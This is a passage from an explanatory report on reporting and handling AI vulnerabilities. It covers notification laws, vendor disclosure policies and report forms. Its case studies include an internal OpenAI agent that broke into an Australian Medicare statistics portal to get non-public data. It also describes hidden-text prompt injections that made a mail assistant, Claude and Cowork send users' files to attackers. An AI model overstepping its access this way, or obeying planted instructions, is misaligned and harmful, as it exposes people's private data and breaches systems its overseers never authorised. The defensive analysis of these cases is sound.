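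The American laws also target the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

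New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced in December 2025 that the act would require large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

| Law | Who notifies | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
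|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA, exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer | Awareness of exploitation | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a remedy | CSIRT and ENISA | 11 September 2026 |
| CRA, severe incident | Manufacturer | Awareness of the incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | CSIRT and ENISA | 11 September 2026 |
| GDPR | Controller | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority | 25 May 2018 |
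| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Link to a serious incident; outer limit runs from awareness | 2, 10 or 15 days | Market surveillance authority | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if life is at risk | 1 January 2026 |
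| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | New York State | 1 January 2027 |

### The clocks for the mail assistant

Suppose the report arrives at 9:00 on a Monday and the vendor supplies a phone app in the EU. No statutory notification deadline starts running that day, because the report shows only a vulnerability. The vendor does have to start investigating, so the report owner asks for a log search that morning. That evening, the mail team blocks attachments to unknown addresses.

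On Wednesday at 14:00 the search finds a match. Two weeks earlier, a private customer received an email with a hidden paragraph, and the assistant sent her payslip to the address in that paragraph. She confirms that she doesn't know the sender. The vendor is now reasonably certain of both an exploited vulnerability and a personal data breach. The CRA early warning is due by 14:00 on Thursday. The fuller CRA notification and the GDPR notice are both due by 14:00 on Saturday, so someone has to be available to send them at the weekend. If an analyst had already seen the suspicious entry on Tuesday afternoon, it is safer to count from then.

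The CRA also requires the vendor, as manufacturer, to inform affected users after becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident. If the vendor is slow to do so, the CSIRT may inform them instead. Disclosing a payslip to a stranger may well pose a high risk under the GDPR, which would generally require telling the person whose payslip it is.

The final CRA report is due 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available, and Monday's block is arguably such a measure. On a strict reading, the report is therefore due two weeks after that Monday, even if the mail team is still working on the permanent repair.

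The AI laws add no notification duties for the vendor here. The model supplier might ask whether the leak counts as a breach of fundamental-rights law, which the code of practice requires to be reported within 15 days, but one leaked payslip seems far from what the drafters had in mind. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are aimed at far more serious events.

If the search had found nothing, the vendor could still have notified a CSIRT voluntarily under Article 15 of the CRA. ENISA's platform doesn't accept voluntary notices yet, though ENISA plans to add them.

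### What an early notice can leave open

A vendor can meet a 24-hour deadline and still follow the rule that it should reproduce a problem before making public claims about it, because an early notice can state what is unknown. The CRA's 72-hour notification need only include information "as available", the GDPR lets a controller supply details in phases, and the AI Act allows an incomplete first report.

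The mail vendor could write on Thursday that a customer's file had reached an unknown address after the assistant processed a hidden instruction, and that attachments to new addresses were now blocked. It could add that it didn't yet know how many other customers were affected, how often the attack works or whether the block stops every version of it. All of this is true even before anyone has reproduced the attack. The vendor would be wrong to write that the problem was limited to one customer, because it hasn't finished checking.

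A notice to an authority is not a public statement, and the platform's rules protect its confidentiality. During coordinated disclosure, the CSIRT that receives the notice may also delay passing it to other countries if security reasons justify the delay. Manufacturers do not have to give affected users every detail, and the European Commission's draft guidance lets them limit technical information to the customers concerned, particularly where publication could help attackers.

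Lawyers may still worry that an early notice will be used against the company. Under the CRA, the mere act of notifying does not increase liability, but CSIRTs pass relevant information to the authorities that enforce the Act. Prompt reporting therefore doesn't protect a vendor with poor security from enforcement, though it avoids the added problem of a late notice.

### The Medicare portal

An Australian case shows what can happen when a company waits to learn more before reporting a breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance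 scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. No notification deadline would have prevented the initial delay, because OpenAI had failed to detect the break-in. Once it knew, OpenAI decided to wait before notifying the agency.

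The email described how the model had run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had also read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it during a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials didn't hear of it until nine days after the email. A vendor's own security inbox may one day receive a message this serious too.

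Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported on 24 September that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had complained publicly about the delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response was "not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

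None of these accounts identifies a statutory deadline that OpenAI missed, and the laws above fit the case poorly. The CRA covers weaknesses in a manufacturer's own product, but here the vulnerable system belonged to the government and the AI agent was the intruder. SB 53 probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the known facts don't suggest a catastrophic risk. The closest match is the EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Counted from 12 August, that limit would have expired on 17 August, but it is doubtful that the code covers an internal agent that broke into an Australian server.

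At the time of the October hearing, the Australian government was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a rule. By December the case had led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and had strengthened the government's argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

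## What surveys show about vendors' policies and report forms

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of them (36 per cent). The policies they found often leave it unclear whether they cover an attack like the one on the mail assistant.

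### Vendors with and without a channel

The researchers took their vendors from nine lists of AI products that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for software buyers. They did not rely on companies' own descriptions because many companies advertise AI while using little of it. The lists cover model providers, coding assistants, chatbot platforms and similar products. For each vendor, they searched security.txt files (a standard place for a website to give its security contact), the main bug bounty platforms and the web, and then checked the company's site.

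The researchers found that 40 per cent of the vendors paid for valid reports and another 16 per cent accepted reports without paying. A further 21 vendors gave little more than a contact address. Model providers did best, with only 8 per cent lacking a reporting channel, while 68 per cent of data science platforms had none. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but they point out that a reporter would probably have missed them too.

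Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent of the sample, mentioned AI problems in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. To check the labels, two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

Policies that mentioned AI were more complete in other ways. For example, 65 per cent of them had a section on response times, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. This is probably because companies with established security teams write better policies on every subject. Adding a paragraph about AI wouldn't necessarily make a vendor respond faster.

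### What the policies accept

The study covered 264 vendors, but only 14 policies took a position on prompt injection. Ten of those put it in scope, an acceptance rate of 71 per cent. The acceptance rates for the other classes have similarly small denominators.

| Class of problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker should not see | 9 | 0 | 100% |
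| Actions the attacker has no authority for | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks (getting a model to break its own safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

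The percentages here are calculated from the counts. The paper also gives 42 per cent for harmful output and 17 per cent for hallucination, which don't match the counts. The difference hardly matters with numbers this small, because one more vendor accepting reports of hallucinations would double the share that do.

The order of the rows is more informative than the exact figures. Vendors accept problems described by the damage but often reject those described by the technique. The mail report fits both "access to data" and "prompt injection", so its chances may depend on which phrase the reporter puts in the subject line. It would be sensible for the reporter to lead with the attachment that reached a stranger, and for vendors to train their analysts to look for the damage whatever the subject line.

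Vendors gave several reasons for exclusions. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five cited poor reproducibility, four accepted a low risk and two said they could not patch the problem. Meta's policy, for example, excludes results that "cannot consistently be reproduced". On a strict reading, that would exclude the mail report, because the attack worked in three of ten attempts. This is a bad rule for a product that anyone can email, since an attacker can send more messages. The vendor could instead ask for the number of attempts and successes, and weigh the success rate against the damage the attack could do.

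One policy in the study has a better test for this case, which is whether the model's output changes the state of a victim's account or data. An attack that makes the assistant send a customer's file passes that test, but one that only makes it write a rude summary does not.

### Three kinds of vendor, and what policies can't tell us

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 proactive because these companies explain how to report at least some AI problems. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and often publish testing guides or severity ratings for them. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, add AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.

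The largest group is the 115 "silent" vendors, which reporters can contact but whose policies do not mention AI. The last 103 are labelled "restrictive", which covers both the seven that refuse AI reports and the 96 that have no reporting channel. A start-up that has never written a policy has not refused reports, and adding a contact address might be enough to fix the problem.

The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that exclude AI add up to 53, but the researchers count only 48 vendors that mention AI. This discrepancy does not change the broad result.

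A more serious limit is that a vendor's policy is weak evidence of what the vendor does. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a policy that didn't mention AI, yet it had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. A company with an excellent policy may leave reports unanswered for months. The researchers sent no test reports and could not see the rules of ten private bounty programmes, so their study can't show how often vendors fix the problems reported to them.

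The sample also favours established AI companies. A smaller firm that adds a rented model to an ordinary product, like the mail vendor, may do worse. In a preliminary look at such firms, the researchers found no policies that specifically invited AI reports. The numbers will soon be out of date. The researchers traced 205 AI-related policy changes between December 2018 and August 2025, and at least 20 companies made such changes in 2024.

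The study recommends that vendors that rent a model either forward relevant reports to the model supplier or tell reporters which supplier they use and where to find its policy. Forwarding seems better for the mail assistant, because an outsider can't know whether the model or the sending tool caused the problem.

### The dispute over scope

Some security researchers think vendors should not treat every successful prompt as a vulnerability. Michael Bargury, for example, argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that a vendor can block one hostile prompt, but someone will find another, often on the same day. He says calling the problem "fixed" then misleads customers, because an attacker can still take over their agent.

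Bargury thinks the real cause is a design choice. A vendor that gives an agent more power accepts more risk, and customers can't judge whether they want that trade-off if reporters must keep every demonstration private. He would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, such as a tool with more access than its designers intended.

He compares hostile prompts to malware. Nobody privately reports each new virus to Microsoft as a Windows vulnerability. Instead, defenders share the virus's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that others can recognise it. The comparison is imperfect because a hash lets defenders recognise a virus without giving anyone a copy, while a published prompt is the attack itself. Publishing only the prompt's hash would not help much, because changing one word produces a different hash.

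The opposing view is that the vendor should judge a report by the security promise the attack broke, so a leak of customers' files to strangers is a vulnerability whatever trick caused it. Most of the policies in the Edinburgh study are consistent with this view, since they define what they accept in general terms and don't mention AI. The CVE Program's rules are also consistent with it, since they forbid rejecting a report just because it involves AI.

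Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and partly because complete prevention may be impossible. OpenAI has argued that model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty because nobody can fix them directly. Google's first reason is convincing when a user persuades a chatbot to swear. The argument that these problems may be impossible to fix fully or directly is much weaker when someone else gets hurt. A vendor may be unable to stop the model from obeying hidden text, but it can stop the mail tool from sending files to strangers.

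For the mail assistant, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The white paragraph is a demonstration, as Bargury would say, and the vulnerability is that one email can cause the assistant to send a customer's file anywhere. The vendor should record the prompt as evidence and the tool's permission as the thing to fix, then group later reports by that permission. If ten people send different hidden paragraphs that all reach the same tool, the vendor should treat them as one vulnerability and can use each paragraph to test the fix.

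Bargury would let the reporter publish the prompt immediately so that customers can see the risk, while under coordinated disclosure the reporter would wait. Waiting makes more sense here because the vendor can block unknown recipients in a day, and customers lose little by learning about the attack after that. If the vendor instead said it would accept the risk permanently, Bargury's argument for telling the public would be much stronger.

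### What report forms ask for

Even a vendor that welcomes a report may not get the facts it needs. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report for AI flaws, legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for passing reports to every affected company. According to Longpre and Appel's summary, the report includes the system's identity, timestamps, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the policies it violates. A coordination centre would then send each report to model developers, application makers and others who may share the problem.

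The proposal led to *FLARE-AI*, in which Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and built a new one. The 12 included forms from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, government and university coordinators, and public databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some of them used early versions of the new form to report real flaws they had found earlier.

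Existing report forms vary widely in length. OpenAI's security form on the Bugcrowd platform has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. The number of required fields ranges from four to 20. Reporters said that long forms discourage people, while recipients said that short ones leave out facts they need.

Longer forms don't necessarily solve this, since most of the forms have no separate field for the model's version or for how the reporter reached the model. Only two of the 12 forms, from CERT/CC and Google, have a question about whether the reporter has already made the problem public or plans to. The answer affects the order of work, because a vendor has less time if the attack is already on social media.

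The new form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which later questions appear. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The form then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter chooses who receives it.

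The example report in the paper shows that a report can be confusing even when the form is good. GPT-3.5-Turbo is listed as the affected model, but the description gives results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. An extraction attack by researchers is also listed under "real-world incidents". An engineer would have to write back to the reporter for clarification before testing anything.

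Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their form brings in more reports or shortens the time to a fix, and they list both as future work. The evidence so far supports only the claim that existing forms omit information that report handlers want.

### What to record when a report arrives

Even with a good form, a reporter can't supply the instructions the vendor gives its model or the version the supplier was running at the time, because she doesn't know them. The report owner has to add these facts from the vendor's own systems, preferably on the first day. This record covers the reported attempts in more detail than a general security log, since testers will have to recreate the same conditions.

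| What to record | Where the mail vendor finds it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each attempt, with time zone | The report, then the server logs | Staff need it to find the right log entries |
| Product version and access route | The report and release records | The website and phone app may handle mail differently |
| Exact model version | Records of requests to the supplier | The supplier may change the model behind the same name |
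| Version of the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions) | The mail team's code history | A small rewording can change the result |
| Tools and their permissions | The assistant's configuration on that day | They determine what a misled model could do |
| Retrieved content | The complete source of the email and its attachments | A screenshot would not show white text on white |
| Settings | Request logs | Some settings control how much the output varies by chance |
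| Full transcript, including tool calls | The report and server logs | An earlier message may have contributed |
| Number of attempts and successes | The reporter | One success could be one in two or one in 500 |

The reporter should include failures as well as successes and, if she changed the wording between attempts, say which version she used each time. Three successes in ten tries with the same email give a rough success rate. If each try used a different email, three successes suggest that some wordings work better than others, which calls for a different test.

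The vendor should write "unknown" where it can't recover a fact. If it didn't log the model version, for example, a guess based on the current version could mislead every later tester. The experts who tried the FLARE-AI form asked for an "unknown" option for much the same reason, though they warned against making it too tempting.

The most urgent step is to stop automatic deletion. In the earlier example, the mail vendor keeps its logs for 30 days, so if the reporter waits three weeks before writing, the vendor has nine days to copy the entries for her attempts. It should also pause deletion of the wider logs needed to search for other victims, or copy them to restricted storage.

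### The restricted original and the sanitised copy

The original report may contain a customer's address, a working password or a stranger's medical letter. The vendor needs to keep it unaltered as evidence, but most people working on the problem don't need to see it, so they work from the sanitised report.

The report owner saves the original exactly as it arrived, including attachments and the header that shows the email's route. Staff then compute a hash of each file with a standard method such as SHA-256. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, and the result will differ if even one character of the file has changed. The vendor should keep the hashes in a separate system, because a person who could alter both the file and its hash could hide a change. A matching hash proves only that the file is the same one the vendor stored, not that the reporter's account is true.

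The vendor should limit access to a few named people, and the storage system should log who opens the file. The vendor also has to stop its own AI tools from reading the original, because the reporter's email contains a working attack. If the security team's inbox uses the same mail assistant, a request to summarise the report could trigger the attack.

To make the sanitised report, someone goes through a copy and replaces whatever testers do not need:

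- **Names and addresses** become consistent labels such as CUSTOMER-1 and OUTSIDE-1, so that readers can still follow who sent what to whom. The list that links labels to real people stays with the original.
- **Passwords, access keys and session tokens** become fake values in the same format. The vendor cancels any real ones first, because removing a password from one document doesn't stop it from working.
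- **Private files** become dummy files of the same type and similar size.
- **Working web addresses** that belong to an attacker become addresses on a test domain that the vendor controls.

FLARE-AI automatically scans free text for personal data and replaces reporters' identities with hashes. A scanner can help with the first pass, but a person should check the result, since software may not recognise that "the head teacher's diagnosis" identifies someone. Someone with a list of likely email addresses could still identify reporters by hashing each address and looking for a match, unless the system adds a secret value to the calculation or uses random labels instead of hashes.

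The sanitiser must keep whatever makes the attack work. For the mail assistant, that includes the white text, its position in the message and probably its exact wording. If someone tidies up the hidden paragraph, the attack may stop working, and testers may wrongly conclude that the vendor has fixed the problem. The exact text can go in a test file restricted to testers, with a plain description in the report for everyone else.

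Testers can then check the copy against the original result. Ten failures in a row would be unlikely at the reported rate, so they are a reason to compare the copy with the original before blaming the reporter.

Child sexual abuse material should never go through this process, because possessing it, including some AI-generated images, is a crime in many countries. FLARE-AI does not accept such reports and refers people to the proper authorities. Child safety organisations recommended sending the evidence to bodies such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and filing a separate report that names only the model and the type of problem. A vendor that receives such material should not forward it, take screenshots or attach it to a ticket. Its lawyers should immediately contact the relevant authority and follow that authority's instructions about the copy already in the inbox.

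If a reporter attaches 200 customer letters to prove a leak, the vendor may need a list of the people affected, but its engineers don't need the letters. Private files like these should not go into chat messages, bug trackers or AI services, where copies are hard to trace and delete.

None of these studies settles how long to keep a report. The GDPR sets no fixed period either, but it requires organisations to delete or anonymise personal data once they no longer need it. The mail vendor could reasonably keep the original until it has closed the report and any dispute, legal claim or regulator's inquiry has ended. It might set a deletion date one year after closure and require a written reason to keep the original longer. When staff delete the original, they must also delete the list of real names and any copies in inboxes, backups or a bounty platform, as far as the law and the platform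 allow. The vendor can keep the sanitised report and its test for as long as the product exists, provided nobody can identify a person from them.

### A sanitised report for the mail assistant

In the invented case, the working copy might look like this. An engineer can read it in two minutes, and it separates what the reporter saw from what the vendor still has to find out.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
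| Report | MA-041, received 5 October 2026, 09:00 UTC. The report owner holds the original; its hash is in the evidence register. |
| Security promise in doubt | Only the customer decides who receives a file from the mailbox. |
| Product | Mail assistant, website version 8.4 |
| Model | Supplier's model, version of 14 September 2026, confirmed from request logs |
| System prompt | Version 31 |
| Tools | Open attachment; send mail to any address without asking the customer |
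| Settings | Standard customer settings; saved configuration attached |
| Setup | OUTSIDE-1 sent CUSTOMER-1 an email about a meeting. A final paragraph, in white text on white, told the assistant to send the newest attachment to OUTSIDE-1. Both accounts belonged to the reporter. |
| User's request | Summarise this email. |
| Expected result | A summary, with no message sent |
| Observed result | In 3 of 10 attempts, the assistant wrote the summary and sent the attachment. In the other 7, it only wrote the summary. |
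| Times | 4 October 2026, between 14:05 and 14:40 UTC; list of attempts attached |
| Test material | One email file with the original hidden wording and a dummy PDF, open to testers only |
| Removed or replaced | Reporter's name, two email addresses, one session token and the contents of the attachment |
| Not yet known | Whether the phone app behaves the same way; whether anyone has used this on a customer |

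The entry for the security promise keeps the team focused on the result it has to prevent. If the mail team blocks this paragraph but a differently worded one still sends the file, the report stays open. A tester who can't reproduce the attack can see from the list of removed items that the real attachment is gone, and can ask whether its contents mattered.

### Pasting private reports into AI services

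Staff may want an AI service to summarise a long report or suggest a repair. If the service's operator trains later models on users' prompts, a private report could help another user find the same vulnerability before the fix is ready. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, raised this risk in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted in April to oss-security, a public mailing list about security in open-source software.

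Greg Dahlman thought training was too slow for this to be the main concern. The list allows an embargo of at most 14 days for problems disclosed to it, and training a large model takes far longer. Even so, he refuses to put clients' data on shared services, and he advised people to assume that anyone who receives a report may leak it. He also warned about coding tools, some of which can read files without asking first.

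Other colleagues told Stanley that new data takes about six months to reach public models, and that some business contracts bar the operator from learning from a customer's prompts. Stanley doubted that every service was that slow or would stay that way. Developers on his projects were already using public AI services to work on embargoed reports because they had so many of them, and some resisted being told to stop. He ended by reminding his colleagues to be careful with shared services and to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

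Even with the training delay, a service may store a prompt for weeks, its staff may review it, and an attacker may break into the account. The mail vendor would do better to approve one service in advance, under a contract that prohibits training on the vendor's data and sets a deletion date. The vendor's staff should give that service only the sanitised report. Any AI tool that reads the attack text also needs to run without access to mail, files or the web, because the hidden paragraph might work on that tool too.

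Participants in the thread also had a deeper disagreement about whether embargoes are still useful. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, assumes that if one person found a bug with an AI model, others can too, so he merges the fix quickly, leaves unnecessary details out of the public note and issues a release. Responding to the same idea, Dahlman said that much depends on the cost of finding the bug. A bug that a small model finds on a desktop computer is easy to rediscover, but one that took tens of thousands of dollars of computing may not be. Tarreau disagrees, because a determined attacker can run a small model repeatedly.

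His view has gained support. The Linux kernel maintainers tell reporters, on the documentation's *security bugs* page, to treat any bug found with AI help as public. By late May, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, could cite the kernel and several makers of DNS servers (software that looks up internet addresses) as examples of maintainers who seemed to agree.

Before copying the kernel's rule, a vendor should consider how its product differs. Open-source projects can ask a whole community to help with a public bug, which was one of Stanley's arguments for openness. The mail vendor's code is private, so outsiders can't repair it. But anyone with an email account can try hidden text on the assistant, so others could easily rediscover the bug. The vendor should therefore keep the report private and assume it has little time. Blocking attachments to unknown addresses on the first evening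 is more useful than negotiating a 90-day embargo.

### Reports written with AI help

AI has also made security reports much easier to write, whether or not the vulnerability exists. The best-documented case is curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, closed the project's bug bounty on 1 February 2026, nearly seven years after it began. In his announcement, quoted by the Linux news site LWN, he complained of "never-ending slop submissions" that took a mental toll and sometimes took a long time to disprove. "Slop" means low-quality material generated with AI and barely checked.

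After curl closed its bounty, Stenberg wrote in his weekly summary of 12 February that reports had become less frequent but that slop had already reached the project's new inbox on GitHub. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, the bounty platform it had left. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem by April. The project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and the team confirmed 15 to 16 per cent of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024.

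The report rate held steady into May, when Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, again put it at double the 2025 rate. That made it four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one report a day. At the April confirmation rate, this means about one real vulnerability a week. His summary for the week to 11 April matches this estimate, with seven reports received and one confirmed. Most reports by then involved help from AI.

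The reports curl received improved after it ended its bounty, but the project also changed platforms twice in about two months, and AI tools were improving throughout. Another vendor therefore can't tell from curl's experience whether stopping payments would have the same effect.

Even a good report may not describe a vulnerability. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg went through 45 findings from an AI scanning tool. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was completely wrong; its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. About 43 per cent of all the reports curl had received earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs. The Linux kernel maintainers also say that most reports to their security team are ordinary bugs.

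These figures come from conventional software, and the rates for AI products may differ. The figures still show why a vendor can't judge a report by how it was written. Curl would have announced vulnerabilities that didn't exist, and perhaps introduced a real one, if it had believed every report, and it would have missed real vulnerabilities if it had rejected everything that looked AI-generated. Asking reporters to disclose their use of AI, as at least one policy in the Edinburgh study does, may help an analyst know what errors to look for, but the disclosure shouldn't decide whether the report is accepted.

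Unlike curl, the mail vendor can compare the reporter's account with its logs, because its assistant runs on its own servers. If she gives the times of her ten attempts, an analyst can look for ten summaries and three outgoing messages. A match makes the report credible before anyone has repeated the attack. If the logs are complete and show no such requests, the analyst can ask for the correct account and times instead of arguing about how the report is written.

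AI tools can do some of this sorting. Jeffrey Walton passed on Anthropic's advice to use advanced models to do a first check of reports and find duplicates. He added that a project relying on these models needs thorough tests of both what its software should do and what it should block. Duplicates are a particular problem with prompt injection because a reporter can generate dozens of slightly different prompts in minutes. A tool could group these for the mail vendor, but a person should approve every rejection, since a wrongly rejected report leaves customers exposed.

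## What happened to four reported vulnerabilities

In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took one hour to reject a report that it later accepted as valid. Less than three months later, the same weakness turned up in a new Anthropic product. Public records are complete enough to trace that case and three others from the first message to the outcome. In all four, text written by an outsider could make an AI feature leak private data. The vendors differed in whether they recognised the problem, how much of it they fixed and what they told customers.

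### Claude's file upload

By the autumn of 2025, Claude could write and run programs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to limit the damage a program can do. Anthropic had recently let those programs reach the internet. By default, they could reach only a short list of domains, mainly sites that supply software packages. The list also included Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its services.

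Security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an attacker could use this last entry to steal data, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. A document with hidden instructions could make Claude save a user's recent conversation to a file and upload it to Anthropic with the attacker's access key instead of the user's, so that the file appeared in the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the data's destination, and Anthropic was an approved one. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes.

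The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then began treating the instructions as suspicious and refused them until he rewrote them. An analyst who tried the first version twice might well have decided there was nothing to fix.

Rehberger sent Anthropic the report on 25 October through HackerOne, the bounty platform. It was closed an hour later as "explicitly out of scope", with the further explanation that it was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed because the default network settings let the data leave regardless of the model's failings. He published his findings, and on 30 October Anthropic told him that such vulnerabilities were in scope and that a process mistake had caused the closure. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that the reversal came after he had gone public. Publication may have prompted it, though Anthropic might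 also have caught the error in a later review.

The first analyst seems to have classified the report by its technique rather than by the damage, as some vendors' policies do. Anthropic corrected that decision and accepted the report within five days, which is quick, but it did not announce a fix at the time. Its documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending information to outsiders, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Rehberger was concerned that people would assume the default setting was safe.

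### The same route in Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an assistant for office work that can read and change files in a folder on the user's computer. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor showed that the same upload route worked in Cowork. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user connects a folder of property documents and adds a file found online that contains invisible instructions. When the user asks for an analysis, Cowork sends a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account, without ever asking for approval.

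PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, it also extracted customer records through Claude Opus 4.5, even though that model resists hidden instructions better. PromptArmor doesn't give a success rate for either model.

PromptArmor said it published at once because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and left users to manage it. Anthropic had called Cowork a research preview with "unique risks". Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that a support page told users to avoid granting access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. But Anthropic was marketing Cowork to people who do not write software, for jobs such as sorting their downloads. PromptArmor quoted the developer Simon Willison, who thought it unfair to expect such people to recognise an attack. Willison (2026)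 linked to the demonstration on 14 January, 81 days after Rehberger's report.

Anthropic's own data supports Willison. Users of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, approved about 93 per cent of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests added up. If programmers stop reading permission requests, a warning on a support page won't do much for an office worker who can't interpret the command on the screen.

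Two days after Willison's post, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer in which its code runs. Anthropic published its full account on 25 May, in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), after the fix was in place. A proxy (a program that inspects network traffic) inside the virtual machine now lets requests through to Anthropic's API only if they carry the access token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key.

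This is essentially what Rehberger recommended in October, when he suggested that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The fix doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack. Anthropic explains that it had treated its approved domains as safe destinations, when approving a domain actually gave Claude access to everything that domain could do. The check had to run on the user's machine because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

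Anthropic gives no date for the fix. If the January demonstration still worked when PromptArmor published it, the fix took between 81 and 212 days from the original report. The May account describes the change only for Cowork, so it does not show whether or when Anthropic closed the route in the chat product where Rehberger found it.

The missing step between October and January seems to have been a regression test. If Anthropic had saved Rehberger's test, adapted it to Cowork and run it before the release, it would have had a good chance of finding the problem. Anthropic may have had such a test and released the preview anyway, relying on its warnings. But it had little time to run one. It built Cowork in about a week and a half, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

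Sources disagree about which product the October report concerned. Security Boulevard and Apostol say it was Claude Code, while Rehberger and PromptArmor say it was Claude's chat product. A team that searched only Claude Code's records could have missed the report.

Anthropic's account in May is unusually candid. The company credits an outside disclosure, admits that it built the faulty part itself, and calls that part's failure its "most consequential incident". The account doesn't report any customer losing files this way. Willison, who often complains that vendors document their sandboxes badly, called it "fantastic". The public communication was good, but an analyst had dismissed the problem in an hour seven months earlier.

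### Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity's response to a report about Comet, its web browser with a built-in AI assistant, began much better. Brave, which makes a competing browser, sent the report. Its staff were examining other companies' assistants while developing a similar feature for their own assistant, Leo.

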